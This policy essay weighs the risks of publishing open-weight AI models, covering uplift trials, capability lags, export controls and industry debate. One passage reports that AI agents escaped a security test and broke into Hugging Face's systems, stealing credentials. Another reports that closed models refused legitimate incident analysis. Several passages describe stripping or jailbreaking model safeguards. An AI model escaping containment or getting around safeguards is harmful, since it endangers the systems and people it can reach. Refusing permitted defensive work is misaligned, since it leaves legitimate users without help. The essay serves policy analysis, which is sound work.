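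Researchers do not agree on how to test whether safeguards resist tampering. Most studies use fine-tuning, but people can also merge a model with another or delete parts of it. A safeguard that resists one kind of change may fail against another. Thousands of altered models are in circulation, and nobody has the means to test them all.

Few developers report even the available tests. Casper and colleagues examined the most downloaded 2025 model families from ten organisations and found six with some description of how the developer had selected training data for safety. None of the developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss came with tampering tests. Some developers may have done work that they did not report, but outsiders have no published estimate of how dangerous an attacker could make most open-weight models.

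Staged release could help fill the gap. A developer can first let customers fine-tune the model through a paid service, while keeping the weights and watching what they do. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using this as a trial run would not want to restrict what customers train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse. This would partly answer the earlier worry that six months of hosting reveals little about what people will do with the weights, though patient attackers might wait until the weights are published.

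### Closed models are vulnerable too

Defenders of open release reply that users also bypass closed models' safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Casper and colleagues also cite several studies that removed closed models' safeguards through the developers' fine-tuning services.

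An assessor should therefore include jailbroken closed models in the baseline, as OpenAI tried to do with o3. How much this lowers the marginal risk depends on the attacker. Suppose a skilled attacker in the earlier example can get 45 points of help by jailbreaking the best closed model. The new open-weight model, at 41, adds nothing for that person unless the two work better together. A novice who gets only 10 points from the closed model could download an altered copy of the new one and get 33. For the novice, the release adds 23 points over closed models alone, but 3 over the altered open-weight model already in circulation, at 30.

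The Financial Times similarly reported that technically skilled groups have broken the safeguards of the most advanced closed models, while people with little expertise can use the altered open ones. The reply shows that closed models carry more risk than their refusal rates suggest, but not that the two kinds of release are equally risky.

### Whether the ability underneath is new

The strongest reply is that removing refusals matters only if the altered model can do something that people can't already get elsewhere. Google told the Financial Times that the removal of safeguards is a known problem for all open models. The reply applies the earlier argument about substitutes to altered models, so the doubts that Williams and colleagues raise about substitutes apply here too.

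The gpt-oss study supports the reply, since the modified model was only slightly better than competing models on most tests. But the developer has to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, and the developers of most popular open-weight models have published no such measurement. Comparing refusal rates isn't enough, because two models that refuse equally often may differ greatly in what they can do once the refusals are removed.

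The reply also becomes less reassuring as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level. They thought that continuing to release models safely would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users training a model for certain tasks, and investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

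A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company does not publish models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Trained refusals can't be a sufficient mitigation for a model with public weights, because anyone can remove them in minutes. To release the weights of a model it considers a catastrophic risk, a developer with this policy would need a safeguard that survives modification. The best evidence so far for such a safeguard comes from small models and a single subject area.

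## Evidence from today's models and the capabilities of future ones

A developer's need for safeguards that survive modification depends on how much harm people could do with the model once its refusals are gone. Test questions measure this only partly, because people still have to act on the model's output. A more direct method is to give people a difficult task, let some of them use a model, and compare the results. Researchers have run several such studies in biology and found little clear benefit from the models.

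A critic of marginal-risk assessment can accept those results and still object to how people use them. An experiment measures what people can do with the models available at the time, but developers and governments cite it to support publishing weights, a practice that continues as models improve. If a later model does make a large difference, people will probably get proof of it only after its weights are public.

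### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the baseline tools. In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people of similar skill to two groups. One group can use the internet but no AI models, and the other can use both. Because the assignment is random, a difference in success that is too big to be luck must come from the model.

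Researchers often express the difference as a risk ratio, the success rate of the group with models divided by that of the group without. If 15% succeed with a model and 10% without, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the models made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the group with models did worse.

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) told hackathon participants to find out how to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The participants typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, the ordinary one and one tuned to stop refusing. Comparing the two can show what removing the refusals adds. But the study had no internet-only group, and critics pointed out that it therefore can't show what the model adds to a search engine.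 Gopal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models, however well safeguarded, would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents.

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each compared people who had access to a language model with a group that had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that most public studies of this kind tested planning on paper or looking up information. A person can write a good plan and still fail at the laboratory bench, so these studies left open whether models help with the laboratory work itself.

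### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the internet-only group.

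Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues set the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

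The group with models could use anything that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered, including OpenAI's o3 and, from August, GPT-5. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions and answers, were off, so the group's access was closer to that of a criminal with unfiltered weights than to that of an ordinary customer. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

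| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, DNA and virus all completed (main outcome) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to the models if they had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but chance could easily have produced the difference. Growing cells was the only task on which the models seemed to help clearly, and people who had them succeeded about six days earlier.

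Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step, so the models may have helped people start tasks and get further, even when they did not finish. Assembling DNA was harder, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and over the eight weeks the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping.

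### What the trial can and can't rule out

Only nine people completed the main outcome. If one more person with a model had succeeded, the two groups would have been level. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so this result alone is compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

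Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range, if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.

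Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of completing a task with the internet alone. The best estimate is that a model raises this to about 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. That interval includes both no uplift and a doubling, but the trial makes a tripling unlikely for mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some positive effect at 85.5%, so summarizing the trial as "no uplift" overstates its result. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

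The conditions of the trial could bias the estimate either way. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on simplified versions of some tasks, so a real attacker would face more difficulty. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them, so a determined attacker might use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

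### Why a result may not apply to the next model

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. By then an open-weight model had roughly matched the best models available when the trial began. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. o3 scores 147.3 on the index, and Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, scores 148.2. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the index doesn't measure how much a model helps in a laboratory. Still, by the time officials could read the published trial, people could probably already download a model with similar abilities to those it tested.

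Some of the obstacles participants met will probably shrink. The models gave wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention that newer tools specialised in biology make far fewer such errors. People are also getting used to working with AI models. Other obstacles may last longer. Participants preferred videos for learning to handle cells and judge their health by eye, and a model that knows more biology doesn't necessarily teach such skills better.

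Higher test scores are a poor guide to which of these effects will be stronger. AISI reported that models first matched its PhD-level baseline for open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Yet models that good at answering questions gave the novices in the trial little measurable help. Extrapolating from test scores may therefore badly overestimate the danger, but extrapolating from the trial means assuming that the gap between models' test scores and the practical help they give will stay as wide as it was in 2025.

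Developers still draw conclusions from comparisons with current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, uses "the marginal-risk approach" to judge the chemical-weapons risk of a new open-weight model. Beam's developers found that its knowledge of chemistry was comparable to that of other open-weight models and remained at the level of general, publicly available science. They also considered the practical barriers outside the model and the wide availability of similar abilities. A much more capable successor would fail the comparison with public science, but it could still pass the one with other open-weight models if those had improved too.

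### Who has to prove what

The same interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, can lead to opposite decisions about whether a developer may publish a model of the kind tested, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Under a rule that allows publication unless somebody shows that the model adds harm, the release goes ahead, because the interval includes 1. If the rule instead forbids publication until the developer shows that the model adds little harm, the weights stay private, because an interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't show that.

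A small, imprecise trial helps a developer under the rule that allows publication by default and hurts the developer under the other rule. An official could instead use the whole range of probabilities and ask whether a six-in-seven chance of some uplift, with a best guess of 1.42, is acceptable given how bad the harm would be. That would avoid an arbitrary cut-off but require an explicit judgement about the harm.

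Critics argue that waiting for proof of harm favours release, even though release can't be undone. The clearest evidence that a model helps attackers is an attack that used it. If only such evidence counts, a developer can't learn that it should have withheld the weights until after it has released them. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) also counts prediction and modelling as evidence, and concludes that policymakers need not wait for observed harm.

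That position is a reply to anyone who dismisses a forecast just because it is a forecast. It doesn't settle how much weight a forecast should get against conflicting trial results, and forecasts about AI and biology have a mixed record. Those who favour openness can also ask why the burden of proof should fall on the developer alone, when nobody has to prove the downsides of withholding a useful model.

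### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Forecasting what open-weight models will be able to do in a few months is much easier than other kinds of forecasting. The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. If the lag is fairly steady, in a few months anyone will be able to download models roughly as capable as today's best closed ones.

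Epoch AI's page of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes two recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The British government's AISI has also measured the lag, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as has the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Date | Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
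|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | the best since January 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

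AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so its two newer results suggest that the lag has narrowed. Its long simulated attacks take place in simulated computer networks, and the best known has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than its separate tasks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated them.

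Open-weight models take longer than these averages to match particular abilities. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 was still below that more than five months later, and Kimi K2.6 passed it in April 2026. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests can make open-weight models look worse than they are, because testers may use outside companies that host the models poorly.

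Tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the latest open-weight model to attract attention for its hacking skills, have produced widely different results. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, estimated that the model was around four months behind leading US systems, while Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos. But the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete only three of 13 long attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. An open-weight model can therefore nearly match a leading restricted model at writing individual exploits but still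 be far behind the best systems at carrying out whole attacks.

Open-weight releases also make abilities public without the protections they had in closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, drawing on a report by TechCrunch, describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, but it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Those refusals probably hid some of Opus 4.7's ability, as they did with gpt-oss, but a user who can't get around them still gets less help from Opus 4.7 than from GLM-5.2.

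The open-weight model may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. At those prices, a criminal with a limited budget could make more than twice as many attempts with the open-weight model.

### What four months leaves

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI published the weights. If a company released a closed model with a new dangerous ability on 1 January and an open-weight model matched it on 1 May, a government laboratory working at CAISI's speed could assess the closed model before the end of January.

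An uplift trial takes much longer. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and nearly eight months from the first session to publication. A team that copied their schedule and began on 1 January, with participants already recruited, would finish the laboratory work at the end of February. It would publish in late August, almost four months after the open-weight model came out. The team could warn the government privately as soon as it had results, but staff in the actual trial learned which participants had used models only after the laboratory work ended.

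Policy takes longer still. The NTIA took nine months to produce its report on open weights. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, then by the end of an inquiry that long they would match the closed models available five months after it began. Legislation would usually take even longer, since lawmakers normally act after such an inquiry. A four-month lag is therefore long enough to test a closed model for hacking skills, but too short to measure its effect on people and then pass a law.

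Developers' own testing can be much shorter than the lag. Z.AI announced in August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time and that Z.AI then published the weights under a permissive licence. Some of the most informative outside results came later, from Anthropic in September and Epoch AI in October. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 for each of six versions. The two-week delay was unusually careful for an open-weight release, but it was too short for findings like these to arrive before the weights were published.

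The warning period is longer for some attackers than for others. The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, so people who rent or own it benefit first. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best closed models within a year. A petty criminal who runs models only on a home computer may therefore get a capability many months after an organised group does.

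### Replies to the objection

Defenders of marginal-risk assessment can first point out that its sixth step already has assessors consider how forecasts of capability would change the result. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, an assessor can run the uplift trial on a closed model and use the result as a forecast for open-weight ones. Hong and colleagues in effect did this, although they presented their trial as a study of current models. The forecast could still be wrong. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the sudden jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

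A second reply is that past warnings went beyond the evidence. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues expected more capable open-weight models to spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. In a trial two years later, novices with much stronger models and a stocked laboratory did no better on the main outcome than novices with the internet. In a companion study, biologists and forecasters with strong records had overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much the models would help. They predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

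This record is a good reason to discount confident predictions about biology, but it doesn't refute them, because Gopal and colleagues gave no date and the trial covered only one generation of models. The record for hacking looks different, because a model can carry out much of an attack without needing a novice to do physical work. AISI found in an earlier report that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, and it has since measured some of its largest jumps. These results show ability in tests, which falls short of showing damage to real victims.

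The third reply is that the lag protects defenders, who can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have a free version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen basic security and adopt AI-assisted defences, and AISI presents its results as support for that advice. The benefit depends on how fast defenders act. Finding flaws early helps little if fixes reach users slowly, and the Firefox result describes attacks on flaws that developers had already fixed but that remained in users' browsers because the fixes had not yet reached them. Four months' warning also helps a software company, which can issue an update in that time, more than a health service that would need new vaccines.

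The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on open-weight and closed models, compare it with thresholds that signal a need to change policy, and act if a threshold is crossed, possibly by restricting access to some weights. This approach avoids restricting models because of a forecast that may prove wrong. It also accepts the critics' point that findings about present models go out of date.

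Monitoring can only work as a warning if it focuses mainly on closed models, because testing a model after it has been published is too late to stop its release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is useful for planning defences, but it could not have informed the decision to release the model. The government would also have to choose its thresholds and obtain any legal powers it needs before a model crosses a threshold. If it began only when CAISI reported a dangerous result from a closed model, it would have about four months to do work that took the NTIA nine months. American rules would still not bind Z.AI or Moonshot, which published the open-weight models in most of these comparisons.

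## The costs of restriction and the case for strengthening defences

The six steps of marginal-risk assessment leave out the drawbacks of keeping weights private. Kapoor and colleagues describe the benefits of open release in a separate part of their paper, with reservations about most of them. Many advocates of openness also argue that governments should put their effort into strengthening society's defences against misuse, because restrictions in one country don't stop developers elsewhere from publishing weights.

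### What people can do with open weights

The developer of a closed model decides alone which requests it will refuse. Kapoor and colleagues compare this power to that of social media companies, because people increasingly get information and communicate through such models. Someone with the weights can change the model's behaviour, so a museum that wants frank answers about a massacre does not have to ask a company to relax its filters. Few people have the skill and computing power to do this, and the same freedom is available to criminals.

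Open weights also help smaller companies compete by letting them build products without paying to train a model. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones. Kapoor and colleagues add that if most products rely on a few models, one flaw can affect all of them, as happened in 2018 with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in Intel and ARM processors. But open developers usually lack the usage data that closed developers use to improve their models. Open weights are also unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply AI chips and computing.

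Some research is impossible without the weights, including much of the work on how models produce their answers. Filters on closed models can also obstruct research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 study that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, for which the researchers needed models without safety filters. The weights alone aren't enough to find out where a model's prejudices come from, or whether the test questions were in its training data. Researchers need the data itself for that, and most open-weight developers don't publish it.

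Open weights allow journalists, auditors and the people a model might harm to test it without the developer's permission. Such outsiders have found problems that developers missed. But openness does not guarantee that anyone will test the model, and outsiders cannot learn from the weights about the workers who prepared the data or what customers do with the model.

A bank or hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep its records there, although this privacy also protects fraudsters. Some closed developers let customers opt out of data collection, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that these developers' practices for storing and sharing data are not always transparent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also considers open models important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

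The benefits of a release, like its risks, have to be measured against what is already available. A developer who argues that a new model adds no risk, because people can already download an equivalent, must accept that it adds little benefit to a hospital that could use the equivalent. Competition is a partial exception, since a second supplier is worth having even if its product is no better. A government considering a ban on all open weights faces a different comparison, because the ban would forfeit the benefits of every model it covered.

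### Defences that work against any model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the framework's 25 authors, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model rarely has information about how its output will be used. A shop and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email asking customers to click a link, and a model that refuses one will refuse the other. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI to a few actors makes society more fragile, because safety then depends on those few never failing. They want policy to build resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from misuse, whatever model people use.

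Phishing shows how this would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals send a million fraudulent emails a month. Filters stop 99% of them, so 10,000 arrive. One recipient in twenty types in a password, so the criminals get 500 passwords. A second check at login, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, stops 80% of the attempts to use them, and the criminals get into 100 accounts.

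A new open-weight model then writes such convincing emails that one recipient in ten is fooled, and the number of stolen accounts rises to 200. If the developer had withheld the model, but criminals could have done 70% of the extra damage with another one, 170 accounts would have been stolen. If email companies instead improve their filters to stop 99.5% of such emails, the number falls back to 100. The better filters also work against criminals who use a stolen model, a foreign model or no model at all.

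The example assumes that the model doesn't help emails get past the filter, which favours the defenders. If it did, and the filter then stopped only 98%, criminals would gain control of 400 accounts. A defence may act on every attack and still work less well against some. Volume can also be a problem. Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated images of child abuse may overwhelm the police who investigate such material.

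Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders have more to gain from AI in software security than attackers do. He reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software with AI before releasing it, while skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI. As support, he points out that models good at deceiving people have been widely available for a few years without transforming attackers' methods. He admits that attackers can modify open-weight models to make them more useful for attacks.

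A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026, which people called "Black October", cast some doubt on this confidence. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who has long argued for open models, treats the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. Reports of strained emergency teams looked to him like "the system working", because more people were repairing software. A disclosed flaw may never be used in an attack, so the wave is better evidence of how fast people can now find flaws than of how much harm results.

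### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest example of defenders using an open-weight model is also an example of defences that don't depend on the attacker's model. Hugging Face runs the site where most developers publish their weights. In July 2026 it found that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attack proceeded and what the company changed afterwards:

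| Stage | What the agents did | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes data | Closed the two weaknesses that let the dataset run code |
| Spread | Took control of the machine, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several internal clusters | Rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and tightened access |
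| Discovery | Carried out thousands of actions before staff stopped them | Changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week |

Hugging Face published this account before it knew which model had run the attack, and every repair would have been the same whichever model it was. Fortune (2026) later reported that the agents were running on a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. They had escaped from a security test. The attack was possible without an open-weight model, though Hugging Face's defences also failed to stop it.

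Hugging Face noticed the attack through a monitoring system that used language models to separate real signs of trouble from routine noise. Its staff then wanted models to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. This meant pasting in large amounts of real attack code, so the closed models blocked their requests. Fortune reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work.

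The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attack data, including the stolen credentials in it, never left the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder legitimate defenders when they most need help, but weaker evidence for publishing weights. Anthropic could have avoided the hindrance by exempting verified security staff from its filters, though the attack data would still have gone to an outside company. A developer could also have licensed the weights privately to Hugging Face. The company writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

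### Rules that stop at the border

A country's restrictions on open weights bind only the developers and users within its reach. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues this in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026). She grants that access controls create friction, raise attackers' costs and buy time. But she compares them to US limits on encryption exports in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. Attackers can use any tool they find, without purchasing rules, while a hospital's security team has a small budget and must follow the law.

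Both sides can cite what the US government did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its new closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards. In between, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, and anyone in the world could download it.

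Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the capability that worried the government. The Next Web notes that supporters of open weights made the same argument a month later, that a restriction removes a capability only from people who follow the rules. The order also showed why some customers want their own weights, since nobody else can switch off a model that runs on their machines.

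Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can still work, but only at "the right chokepoints", the points in a supply chain that a government can block. The June order blocked one, because all use of a closed model passes through its developer, but it also cut off many harmless customers. A file that thousands of people have copied has no such point. A government that wants to limit foreign open-weight models therefore has to act earlier, by restricting what their developers need to build them.

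Anthropic favours the earlier step. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to prevent smuggling. He argues that without American chips Chinese developers can't build models more powerful than American ones. Despite the controls so far, they have built very strong ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Amodei attributes much of the Chinese progress to smuggled chips and to distillation, training a model on another model's answers, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

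A domestic ban on using Chinese models would do even less against criminals, who would ignore it, and would mostly affect companies and laboratories. The National Law Review reported that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. According to Atlantic Council commentary published that July, a ban would hurt American start-ups and scientists, who regularly use open models. Brookings warned that other countries might retaliate.

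The supply of foreign models also depends on foreign governments. China's commerce ministry reportedly discussed limits on sending weights abroad with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.AI), according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. By October there was a formal proposal for export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing does not yet intend to stop the flow of models but is showing that it can. If Beijing did stop it, limits in the United States would matter much more.

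The strength of the enforcement argument also depends on the model. If an American developer wants to publish a model no better than Kimi K3, blocking the release denies criminals very little. If the model is as good at attacking software as the best closed models, blocking it keeps the public from downloading that ability until a foreign developer catches up, which takes several months by recent measurements.

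### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

The release of Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington, who considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distilling American models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft had organised. The first signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend. The letter eventually had about 270 signatories, but Anthropic did not sign it.

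The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and changes to them are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject a ban. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders can't examine. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to fund shared data and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter contains no estimate of harm, and its main evidence is the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The comparison is imperfect, since programmers can find flaws by reading source code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way.

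Amodei replied within days. Anthropic, he wrote, has never called for a ban on open weights, and models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His chief fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression, and it makes no difference to that danger whether the weights are public. Misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks comes second, and there he thinks open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones. He agrees with the signatories on more points than the absence of Anthropic's name suggests:

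| The signatories' claim | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access and give customers control | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Specific laws, not sweeping limits, should deal with unlawful distillation | Agrees |
| More people with the weights means better safeguards | Not necessarily |
| Wide access helps defenders | The opposite is at least as likely |
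| Protections should follow demonstrated harms | Developers should test capable models before release |

Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. He does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. Scott Alexander noticed this gap on Astral Codex Ten, pointing out that Anthropic endorsed open weights without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers couldn't publish models that failed, the testing rule might in time stop the release of the best open-weight models, even without a ban on open weights.

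Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open-weight models, many other signatories build on the models, and Anthropic competes with them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. These interests are a reason to check each claim, especially the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which probably holds for some threats and not others.

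### Biology, vetted access and the scope of the rules

Supporters of restricted release think resilience is a poor answer in biology because the defences are slow. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He says producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

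Advocates of resilience can reply that an attack can be stopped at other points. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information may not be the main barrier to making a biological weapon, and that defences may be stronger at later stages. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, can screen orders, whichever model advised the customer. This reply depends on the attacker needing something that others can control. If Amodei is right that widely available materials would be enough, much of the reply fails. The 2025 laboratory trial doesn't settle the matter, because it gave participants their materials and tested older models.

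Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. Its answer does not show that the instructions would have worked, and someone would still have had to carry them out to make a weapon.

Alexander is less alarmed about biology than Amodei, though he calls it scarier than hacking. He looked up attacks by non-state groups and found that the median number of deaths was zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the government reaction he predicts could come after the first few deaths. He admits that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that a small attack may not come first as a warning. Even a quick ban would not recall the models already published.

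Supporters of restriction reply that developers can give defenders access to models with strong hacking abilities without publishing the weights. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restricts access to its Mythos model, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. In both programmes, the developer chooses who gets the strongest tools and can withdraw access. In July, Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at producing working attacks. Vetted defenders therefore had an advantage, though a temporary one.

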